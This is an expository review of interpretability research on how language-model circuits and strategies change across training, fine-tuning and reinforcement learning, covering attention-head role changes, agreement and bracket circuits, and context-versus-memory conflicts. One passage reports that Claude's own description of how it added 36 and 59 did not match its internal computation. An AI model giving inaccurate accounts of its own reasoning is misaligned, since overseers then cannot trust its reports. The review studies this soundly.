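Curt Tigges and colleagues, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, examined how models complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the finished models find it in three steps:

1. Some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. A second group uses this information to steer later heads away from "John".
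3. "Name-mover" heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", while other heads lower the logit of the repeated one.

In the model with 160 million weights, the heads that perform these steps changed during training. One name-mover head took on its role after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped performing it at about 30 billion (roughly step 14,000). Late in training, a head that continues sequences such as the days of the week lost this function just as another head gained it. The model's performance stayed stable.

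To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues tested each step at many checkpoints. They ablated the heads that should carry out the step, then divided the effect by that of ablating every component that could influence it. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and it did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. The algorithm apparently stayed the same even as different heads took over its steps.

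This test can detect only the final algorithm and began after every type of head had appeared, so it would have missed an earlier strategy. It also covered only one of the study's four tasks.

The name-mover head may have dropped out abruptly, or its influence may have been shrinking for some time. Its test score reflects what it attends to and copies, not how much it adds to the logit for "Mary". Plotting that contribution for every name-mover head around step 14,000 would help distinguish the two possibilities. A slow shift in contribution from one head to another would favour gradual reweighting, while a collapse between two neighbouring checkpoints would favour an abrupt change.

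### Heads that take on another role

A head can also change function during training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown by a prompt's examples. If a prompt lists pairs of opposites and ends with "tall", an induction head looks for an earlier "tall" and copies what followed it, which doesn't help if "tall" hasn't appeared before. A function-vector head can pass on something like "give the opposite", so that later layers produce "short".

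To measure induction, the researchers repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and recorded how strongly a head attended to the token it should copy. To measure the other role, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer showed the task. They then inserted the head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much this restored the right answer.

In seven Pythia models, induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000, then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector scores started to rise around step 16,000 and kept rising until the end of training. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had earlier scored as high on induction as the specialized induction heads, but their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a high function-vector score to a high induction score.

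By the end of training, function-vector heads mattered more for answering questions from examples. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, as long as the best function-vector heads stayed in place. But in models with more than 345 million weights, induction heads mattered more for the drop in loss between early and late tokens, the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. The older mechanism therefore remained useful, and the network as a whole seems to have accumulated mechanisms.

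It is less clear what happened inside a single head. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the view that a head stops performing induction once the more effective mechanism develops. Alternatively, the head may do both, and its induction score may fall because it divides its attention between them. Yin and Steinhardt counter that removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still does a lot of damage. This shows that such heads matter, but a head with a reduced induction score may still do some copying.

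A more direct test would disable only the former induction heads at the end of training. If the model then got worse at continuing repeated random sequences, those heads had kept their old role when they took on a new one. The speed of the change is also uncertain, because the study used only eight checkpoints per model. Pythia has many more checkpoints, so researchers could check whether a head changes roles within 1,000 steps or over tens of thousands.

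### Agreement first, a compact circuit later

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked one grammatical skill, subject-verb agreement, down to individual neurons. A model should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and a pair counts as correct only if the model prefers the right verb in both cases. They tested Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights, and ten training runs of a 410-million-weight model with different random seeds.

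At step 512, all the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and each got less than 2% of pairs right. By step 2,000, the median score of the ten runs was 96.9%. It had fallen to 91.7% by the end of training, at step 143,000.

A circuit forming abruptly could explain the early jump, but a gradual change could also produce a jump in this all-or-nothing score. Because the models first favour singular verbs, they get almost no pairs right until the subject's influence outweighs that bias, even if that influence grows steadily. Plotting the influence over training would distinguish the two explanations. But Pythia has only one checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000, so researchers would have to repeat that part of training and save more checkpoints.

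After step 2,000, the mechanism kept changing although the behaviour hardly did. To measure how much a group of components controls the verb, Yao and colleagues used two quantities:

necessity = (G − G_average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

G is the model's preference for the right verb, measured as a difference in log probabilities. G_average is the preference when the group's activity is set to its average. G_swapped is the preference when the group's activity comes from the other sentence in the pair, and G_other is the preference on that other sentence. For a small circuit in the finished Pythia-1B, the four values were 3.48, 0.76, −2.29 and −3.48. The circuit's necessity was therefore 2.72 / 3.48, or 78%, and its sufficiency was 5.77 / 6.96, or 83%.

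That circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. The researchers pruned it partly by hand, and they don't consider it the complete mechanism.

They also counted how many neurons at the subject's position were needed to reach 50% on both measures. The number generally fell until about halfway through training, but not steadily. In Pythia-1B, it fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. In two of the ten smaller runs, it rebounded sharply at steps 83,000 and 123,000, when their training loss spiked. The counts are approximate because the researchers tested groups whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them.

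*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a similar order in how language models learn facts. A rough, unstable circuit forms quickly, then its structure settles and training makes it more efficient.

Of the 21 important neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still in the corresponding group at the end of training. The attention heads changed more. In Pythia-1B, two heads in the last layer at first carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end.

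The neurons changed route along with the heads. Early in training, those in Pythia-1B worked mainly through one of the last-layer heads. Some then worked through both that head and a new one, and by the end most worked mainly through the new one. This mixed period favours gradual reweighting. An abrupt switch would be more plausible if measurements at every saved checkpoint showed most of the neurons changing route between one checkpoint and the next.

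Yao and colleagues compare the circuit's shrinking to grokking, but the models already did well on the test sentences at step 2,000, so the early circuit was not just memorizing. The early and late circuits also perform the same task, so the change is mostly in which components perform it.

One result hints at a change in strategy. Pythia-1B's score fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end of training, and its errors at the end occurred when the noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet". If nearby nouns cause more errors in the later circuit, the model's pattern of answers has changed. Comparing its preferences on each sentence at the two checkpoints would show how much the pattern changed.

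### Three heads for matching brackets

Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun also studied Pythia-1B, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They gave the model strings of nested brackets, and it had to close the most recent bracket that was still open. They measured its performance as the logit of the correct closing bracket minus the logit of a randomly chosen wrong one.

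They then removed individual heads by setting their output to zero. The numbers below show how much removing each of three heads in layer 7 reduced the correct bracket's lead on strings with two types of bracket. A negative number means that removing the head increased the lead.

| Head removed | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 4 | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
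| Head 5 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Head 2 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The influence of these heads seems to fluctuate rather than pass cleanly from one to the next, though the table has no margins of error. The largest number in each column belongs first to head 4, then to head 5, then to head 2, but head 2 was already almost as important as head 5 at step 3,000. All three heads helped at step 5,000, including head 4, whose removal had improved the result at step 3,000.

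Removing heads one at a time can also miss effects that they produce together. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads in the first layer reduced the lead by 2.80 on strings with four types of bracket, while the effects of removing each head separately added up to only 0.08. At the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the separate effects added up to 1.33. The intact model's lead was about 3.5 at both points, so the heads' contributions had changed without changing the overall result.

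The same joint test would help interpret the three heads in layer 7. If removing them together had a steady effect while their separate effects varied, they would be contributing to one function in changing proportions. In an abrupt takeover, one head's separate effect would jump to nearly the whole joint effect between neighbouring checkpoints.

The measured effect of removing heads also depends on the method. In one test of the first-layer heads, setting their outputs to zero reduced the lead by 1.78, but replacing the outputs with their averages reduced it by only 0.14. Heads 4 and 5 might therefore look less harmful late in training if the researchers used averages.

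The circuit as a whole became more compact, as the agreement circuit did. Recovering 80% of the lead took 24 components at step 1,000 and 13 at the end, although the number rose slightly along the way. Ji and colleagues identified 26 components in the finished model that help it track open brackets. Removing the directions that represent this information from early components reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions made little difference.

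This test was run only on the finished model, so it doesn't establish that the model used the same strategy earlier in training. A cruder strategy would be to close whichever type of bracket opened last, even if it has already been closed. After "( [ ]", that strategy gives "]", while keeping track of open brackets gives ")". Testing such strings at each checkpoint would show whether the strategy changed during training, as the heads did.

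### Stages in the shape of the loss landscape

Another approach divides training into stages without first identifying a circuit. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the weights). Their language model was a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million weights.

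They estimated how many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well as the current one. Consider all those whose loss is higher by no more than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

where λ (lambda) is the local learning coefficient. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the volume becomes 10 times smaller when λ is ½, and 100 times smaller when λ is 1. A higher λ means that the weights have less freedom to vary, so researchers treat it as a measure of complexity.

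Hoogland and colleagues plotted λ over training, smoothed the curve and placed a stage boundary wherever its slope came close to zero. A boundary is therefore a pause in the change of complexity, not a jump in behaviour. They then looked for other changes in each stage:

| Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common phrases of three or four tokens and begins to use position |
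| 6,500 to 8,500 | First-layer heads start to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The idea of using pauses comes from the theory that Carroll and colleagues also borrowed, which is about Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference assigns probabilities to all possible settings of the weights. With n examples, it favours regions where n × loss + λ × log n is low. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a complexity, λ, that is 5 higher. If these are the only two regions and smaller terms don't matter, the more complex region has 19% of the probability with 4,000 examples and 98% with 4,600. As examples are added, Bayesian inference can therefore shift quite suddenly from one solution to another and stay there for a while.

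Hoogland and colleagues say the connection between this and ordinary training is not yet understood. They expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief pauses between them. A boundary may not require a pause, because if one gradual change raises complexity while another lowers it, the total can rise and then fall. Its slope is then zero at the peak, even though neither change has stopped.

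Findings about the induction circuit depend heavily on the measure used. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same small model. They estimated how strongly each head supports or opposes particular continuations, then mapped the tokens, placing those with similar patterns near one another. On these maps, tokens that complete a repeated sequence had not separated from the rest by step 9,000 but had by step 17,500.

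That looks like a circuit forming between the two mapped checkpoints. But Wang and colleagues chose those checkpoints to match the ends of Hoogland's stages, so the maps are not independent evidence for the stage boundaries. Their continuous curves show the induction signal growing slowly from about step 2,000 and rapidly from sometime before step 10,000. The connection between the circuit's two layers also strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, while most of the change in copying behaviour came after step 8,500.

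The circuit may have assembled gradually and had visible effects only later, or the early connections may have done nothing until other parts were in place. Cutting the connection at step 5,000 would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model became slightly worse at predicting repeated sequences, the circuit was already working and later training strengthened it. If nothing changed, that would strengthen the case for a more abrupt start. Even then, the two stages in which the circuit forms last 10,500 steps, or 21% of training.

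This approach may not work for larger models. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, the usual way of estimating λ moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. If the weights are kept close enough to their original values to avoid this, the estimate reflects the researchers' starting assumptions instead of the model.

They therefore used smaller disturbances and measured how steeply the loss rises around each component's weights. Changes in this steepness had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing the component. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, when they compared each component's steepness with the typical removal effect across the whole model. The measure can therefore indicate when the model is changing, but it is much less useful for identifying which head is taking over.

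Across four training runs of the small model, different heads became induction heads, but the overall organization was similar. The runs differed in their parts, while the stages within a run may involve different strategies. For example, a model that uses only the current token makes the same prediction after "Durs" in every text, while an induction head's prediction depends on what followed "Durs" earlier in that text.

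The model came closest to predicting from the current token alone at around step 900. It may later have dropped that strategy, or kept it and added corrections from longer phrases and induction. To find out, researchers could track how much the strategy contributes to the logits. Its contribution would stay level if later strategies were added to it and shrink if they replaced it.

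## 2023 to 2026: Choosing between strategies by question, and what later training changes

A child usually picks one method to suit each sum. A network runs the same layers on every question, so several strategies may contribute to a single answer. Researchers have tested whether language models choose between strategies or blend them by asking questions where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

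### When memory and the prompt disagree

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A model answers "Warsaw" if it uses its memory and "London" if it uses the prompt. The paper's roughly 63,000 prompts were made by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals.

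Pythia-1.4B gave the remembered capital 43% of the time and the city in the prompt 26%. It relied on memory more for countries that were common in its training text. Larger models relied on memory more often, starting with the most common countries. As in Siegler and Shrager's simulation of children, this pattern could arise without a step that evaluates each question.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt that states a false fact, then repeats the sentence without its last word: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights, copied the false answer 96% of the time.

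Both groups estimated how much each attention head raised the logit of one answer relative to the other, then changed the strength of the most influential heads. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the second study and added a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Study | Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | Multiply the output of one "memory head" by −0.7 | Answers from the prompt rise from 26% to 86% |
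| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | Strengthen the same head | Remembered answers rise from 43% to 50% |
| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Multiply two heads' attention to the false answer by 5 | True answers rise from 4% to 50% |
| Ortu and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | The same for three heads | True answers rise from 30% to 50% |
| Dotsinski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Disable one head or strengthen two others | True answers rise from 15% to 22% |

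The largest effect in the table overstates how much the model depends on one head. Multiplying the head's output by a negative number makes it suppress the remembered capital, which is a stronger change than removing the head. The head mostly promotes geographical words, and when Yu and colleagues made the same change on questions about other subjects, answers from memory and answers from the prompt both became rarer. The head therefore seems to carry one kind of knowledge rather than act as a general switch between memory and prompt.

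The two GPT-2 heads attend to the false word "Google" and lower its logit, but do little for "Apple", so they aren't recalling facts. Strengthening them made true answers more common by weakening the copying of the false word.

Some of the true answers may not have come from memory either. Dotsinski and colleagues found that over half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers. Nearly all of these required the model to name the company that makes a product, and the product's name usually began with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator", so a model could copy "Honda" from the name. Changing the two heads made true answers more common than false ones in only three subject areas, including vehicles and computers.

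### Signs of blending

A model that has to answer with a single city, such as Warsaw or London, will look as if it chose one strategy even if its circuits blend several. To tell choosing from blending, researchers have to measure what the losing strategy contributes.

In GPT-2, the logits of the true and false answers both grew from layer to layer and ended at around 15. This favours blending, though part of the growth for "Apple" may only reflect that a company name fits the sentence, which would raise the logit of "Samsung" too.

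If models chose between memory and the prompt, we might also expect separate attention heads for each. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) sorts heads into "memory heads" and "context heads", and reports that pruning the conflicting heads could increase the use of memory by 44.0% or of the prompt by 38.5%. But Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the most influential heads contribute to the use of both sources. They tested Gemma-2b on questions about capitals, with a false claim in the prompt that was either a single sentence or a coherent passage with supporting detail. Removing one head raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 13 percentage points when the claim was a single sentence, but lowered it by 17 points when it was a passage. The effect of removal reversed in this way for two of the four most influential heads.

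The heads also affect one another. With the coherent passages, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the three most effective heads raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing any one of the ten alone had raised the probability. This is hard to reconcile with two separate strategies and a switch between them.

### What tips the balance

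Even if both strategies contribute to every answer, something in the question could change how much each contributes. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) varied how authoritative a false claim sounded. Qwen2.5-7B followed the prompt 90% of the time when the prompt made a confident claim, such as that the grass "is definitely purple", but only 14% of the time when the prompt described the claim as an unverified rumour.

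They first used true claims to find the direction in which authoritative wording shifts the model's internal activity. They then took pairs of prompts with the same false claim, one authoritative and one not, and swapped only the activity along that direction. They scored the result as

(increase with the weak wording + decrease with the strong wording) / original gap

where each term is a change in how often the model follows the prompt. The score was 0.68 in Qwen, 0.56 in Llama and 0.30 in OLMo, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect. Because the formula adds two changes, a swap that completely reversed the models' behaviour would score 2. On average, each swap therefore reproduced about 34%, 28% and 15% of the effect of the wording.

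So the models do use this information when they answer, but it accounts for only part of the effect. It also isn't a general setting for how much to trust the prompt. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction found with colours scored 0.09, compared with 0.57 for a direction found with materials.

Children adapt their strategies to the difficulty of a problem, and models similarly rely on memory for well-known facts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when both the prompt and memory could supply an answer, Llama followed the prompt 85% of the time on the facts it was least certain about and 54% of the time on those it was most certain about. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on capitals with 31 models and found that how commonly a country is mentioned had a clear effect in 17 of them. The effect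 was absent in two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, perhaps because they had seen enough training data to learn even rare facts well.

The wording of a question can matter far more than the fact it asks about. Replacing a plain question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" and similar openings changed the share of answers given from memory by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens of unrelated biology between the false claim and the question raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. A measurement of how often a model uses each strategy therefore applies only to the set of prompts tested.

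A low share can also mean that a model couldn't use a strategy. The smaller Pythia models couldn't identify who wrote any of the books in the test, even without a false claim in the prompt, so when they followed the prompt, they had no remembered answer to give instead.

### Counting written solutions

When a language model writes out its working, researchers can sample many solutions and count the methods used, much as Siegler did with children. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echo Chamber* during reinforcement learning, in which the model generates solutions, receives a reward when the final answer is right, and becomes more likely to produce solutions like the rewarded ones.

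They trained models from scratch on mathematical text and worked problems in three recognizable formats: short programs (TinyGSM), programs in a different style (OpenMathInstruct1), and ordinary sentences (OpenMathInstruct2). They then applied reinforcement learning with school-level word problems and tracked the share of answers in each format.

| Model size (weights) | Formats in pretraining | Format that took over | Most accurate format at the start? |
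|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 4 times | TinyGSM | Yes |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 8 times | OpenMathInstruct1 | No |
| 150 million | All three | TinyGSM | Yes |
| 1 billion | All three | Ordinary sentences | No |

In the first run, 62% of solutions were initially in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Within one pass through the training problems, nearly all were in the TinyGSM format.

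A simplified calculation shows how a minority method can become the majority. Suppose a model keeps only its correct solutions and learns to reproduce their mixture of formats. If TinyGSM programs are right 40% of the time and solutions in the other format 20%, the ratio of TinyGSM to the other format doubles each round, from 28:62 to 56:62, 112:62 and 224:62. After three rounds, TinyGSM programs make up 78% of these solutions.

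This explains why the most accurate format usually took over, but not the two exceptions. In the second run, the other format took over and overall accuracy fell, even though TinyGSM programs were more accurate and the starting shares were similar to those in the first run. In the larger model, ordinary sentences took over despite having the smallest starting share. Accuracy within each format also changes during training, so a format that starts out less accurate may take over because it improves faster. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to reach correct answers in ordinary language.

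The counts look more like replacement than overlapping waves, because one format took over quickly and the rest almost disappeared. But this depends on the training method. When Zhao and colleagues strengthened the penalty for departing from the pretrained model, some solutions in ordinary sentences remained and the final accuracy was about the same. Losing the other formats may also hurt performance over many attempts. In a run where one format took over completely, the model's single answers became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right fell slightly.

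Besides changing the share of each format, reinforcement learning helped models with a billion weights do better on a harder set of problems that wasn't used in this training, in one case raising the score from 33.4% to 43.8%. It also led to smaller changes within a format. For example, models increasingly used one style of quotation mark in TinyGSM programs.

The formats are only a rough substitute for strategies, since a program and a paragraph can describe the same steps. Totals over a whole test also don't show whether a model chooses a format by question. A model that writes programs for hard problems and sentences for easy ones could have the same totals as one that picks a format at random. Researchers could tell the two apart by sampling each problem many times and comparing how often the model uses each format at different levels of difficulty, as Siegler compared children's strategies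 on easy and hard sums.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Researchers who count strategies in written solutions assume that the model uses the steps it writes. Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its internal computation, but it gave that description after answering. When a model writes its working before its answer, the working can influence the answer, but it may not. The model could work out a digit internally and write the carrying steps only because its training text contains them.

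A program is a partial exception. If a computer runs it, the written steps determine the result, whatever led the model to write them.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested how much written steps matter when a language model does addition. It compared three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, taken after training on example answers, after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally after reinforcement learning. It did not measure how often the model used each method.

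In one experiment, three checkpoints of a model each answered questions using written steps produced by the others. All three were more accurate with the final checkpoint's steps than with those from earlier checkpoints, and they performed about equally well when given the same steps. The improvement therefore came mainly from writing better steps, and less from using them better. Because each stage of training also used different data, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

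Dalton also blocked the model's attention to particular statements while it continued a solution. Blocking the statement that used a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", changed the relevant digit no more often than blocking a random statement. The same carry was often available to the model in the line before. In the final checkpoint, blocking both lines changed the digit more often than blocking two random lines.

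This is evidence that the final checkpoint used its written carries. However, the effect may not come from the carry alone, because blocking the two lines also disrupted other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing.

The result also shows why strategy counts are hard to correct. Suppose that all of a model's solutions describe carrying, and that blocking one carry statement changes the answer in 10% of them. Counting written methods would put carrying's share at 100%, and the blocking test would put it at 10%. Both could be wrong, because the model may write some carries without using them and may recover others from nearby text when those are blocked. A count of written methods is safest as a measure of what a model writes. To use it to count the computations behind the answers, researchers need tests that block every place where the same information appears.

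### What fine-tuning leaves in place

When reinforcement learning reduces a format's share to nearly zero, the model may still be able to produce it. More generally, fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a narrower task) could remove old mechanisms or only change how much the model uses them. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a version of Ministral-3 trained to follow instructions gave remembered capitals 41.4 percentage points more often than the original, while a version trained for reasoning gave them 13.8 points less often. These opposite shifts would be easy to explain if both strategies remained and only their influence changed, but the answers alone can't establish that.

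Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside fine-tuned networks for abilities learned earlier. They trained small transformers to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so a network could keep counting a and add 1. On a string with four a's and seven b's, this shortcut gives 5 instead of 7. Networks with little earlier practice at counting b did well only when the shortcut worked, which suggests that they had made a small adjustment to the old ability instead of learning a new one.

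To find out whether the old ability had survived, Jain and colleagues used three methods:

- **Pruning:** they searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve performance on the old task. After gentle fine-tuning, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a, while performance on the new task fell.
- **Reading internal activity:** a simple classifier could often still recover the number of a's from the network's middle layers.
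- **Brief retraining:** they trained the network on the old task again and measured how quickly it recovered.

Fast recovery is informative only when compared with how fast a network that never had the old ability learns it, because an easy task might be learned quickly either way. Networks that had often counted b before fine-tuning recovered the ability to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison network that had originally learned to count b instead of a needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only with larger updates. The shortcut networks therefore had only a modest speed advantage. Pruning gives stronger evidence, because removing a few neurons is unlikely to create an ability to count that wasn't already there.

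The researchers repeated the retraining test with models that wrote short stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Some versions still wrote many twists before retraining, so we can't conclude much from their quick recovery. The fairest comparison uses two versions whose twist rate had fallen to 12%, the same rate as a model that had never seen twists in training.

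| Retraining steps | Two models that once wrote twists | Model that never had |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% and 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

The old ability seems to have survived, but survival isn't guaranteed. In the counting experiments, larger updates during fine-tuning sometimes made the old information harder to read. Fine-tuning normally uses much smaller updates than pretraining, which may be one reason it preserves mechanisms that pretraining would replace.

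Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found a similar pattern in a larger model, Llama-7B. The model read which object was in each of seven boxes and then had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". In the original model, a circuit of 72 attention heads reached the same accuracy as the whole model. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions:

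| Version | Whole model | Same 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic, with a restricted set of weight changes | 82% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic, without that restriction | 82% | 72% |

In the versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, the old circuit outperformed the entire original model, but it no longer accounted for all of their performance. The researchers searched for the circuit again in these versions and found 175 heads, including most of the original ones. The heads still worked by tracking the position of the right box in the text. Fine-tuning therefore improved the old mechanism and added to it, which is closer to accumulation than to replacement.

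Dalton's study offers more recent but weaker evidence of survival. Simple classifiers could read carries from the model's internal activity about equally well before and after reinforcement learning. But when Dalton tried to change a carry by copying in activity from another sum, in 64 attempts the model never gave the complete answer that the new carry should have produced. These tests could not show that the model used the carry information to add.
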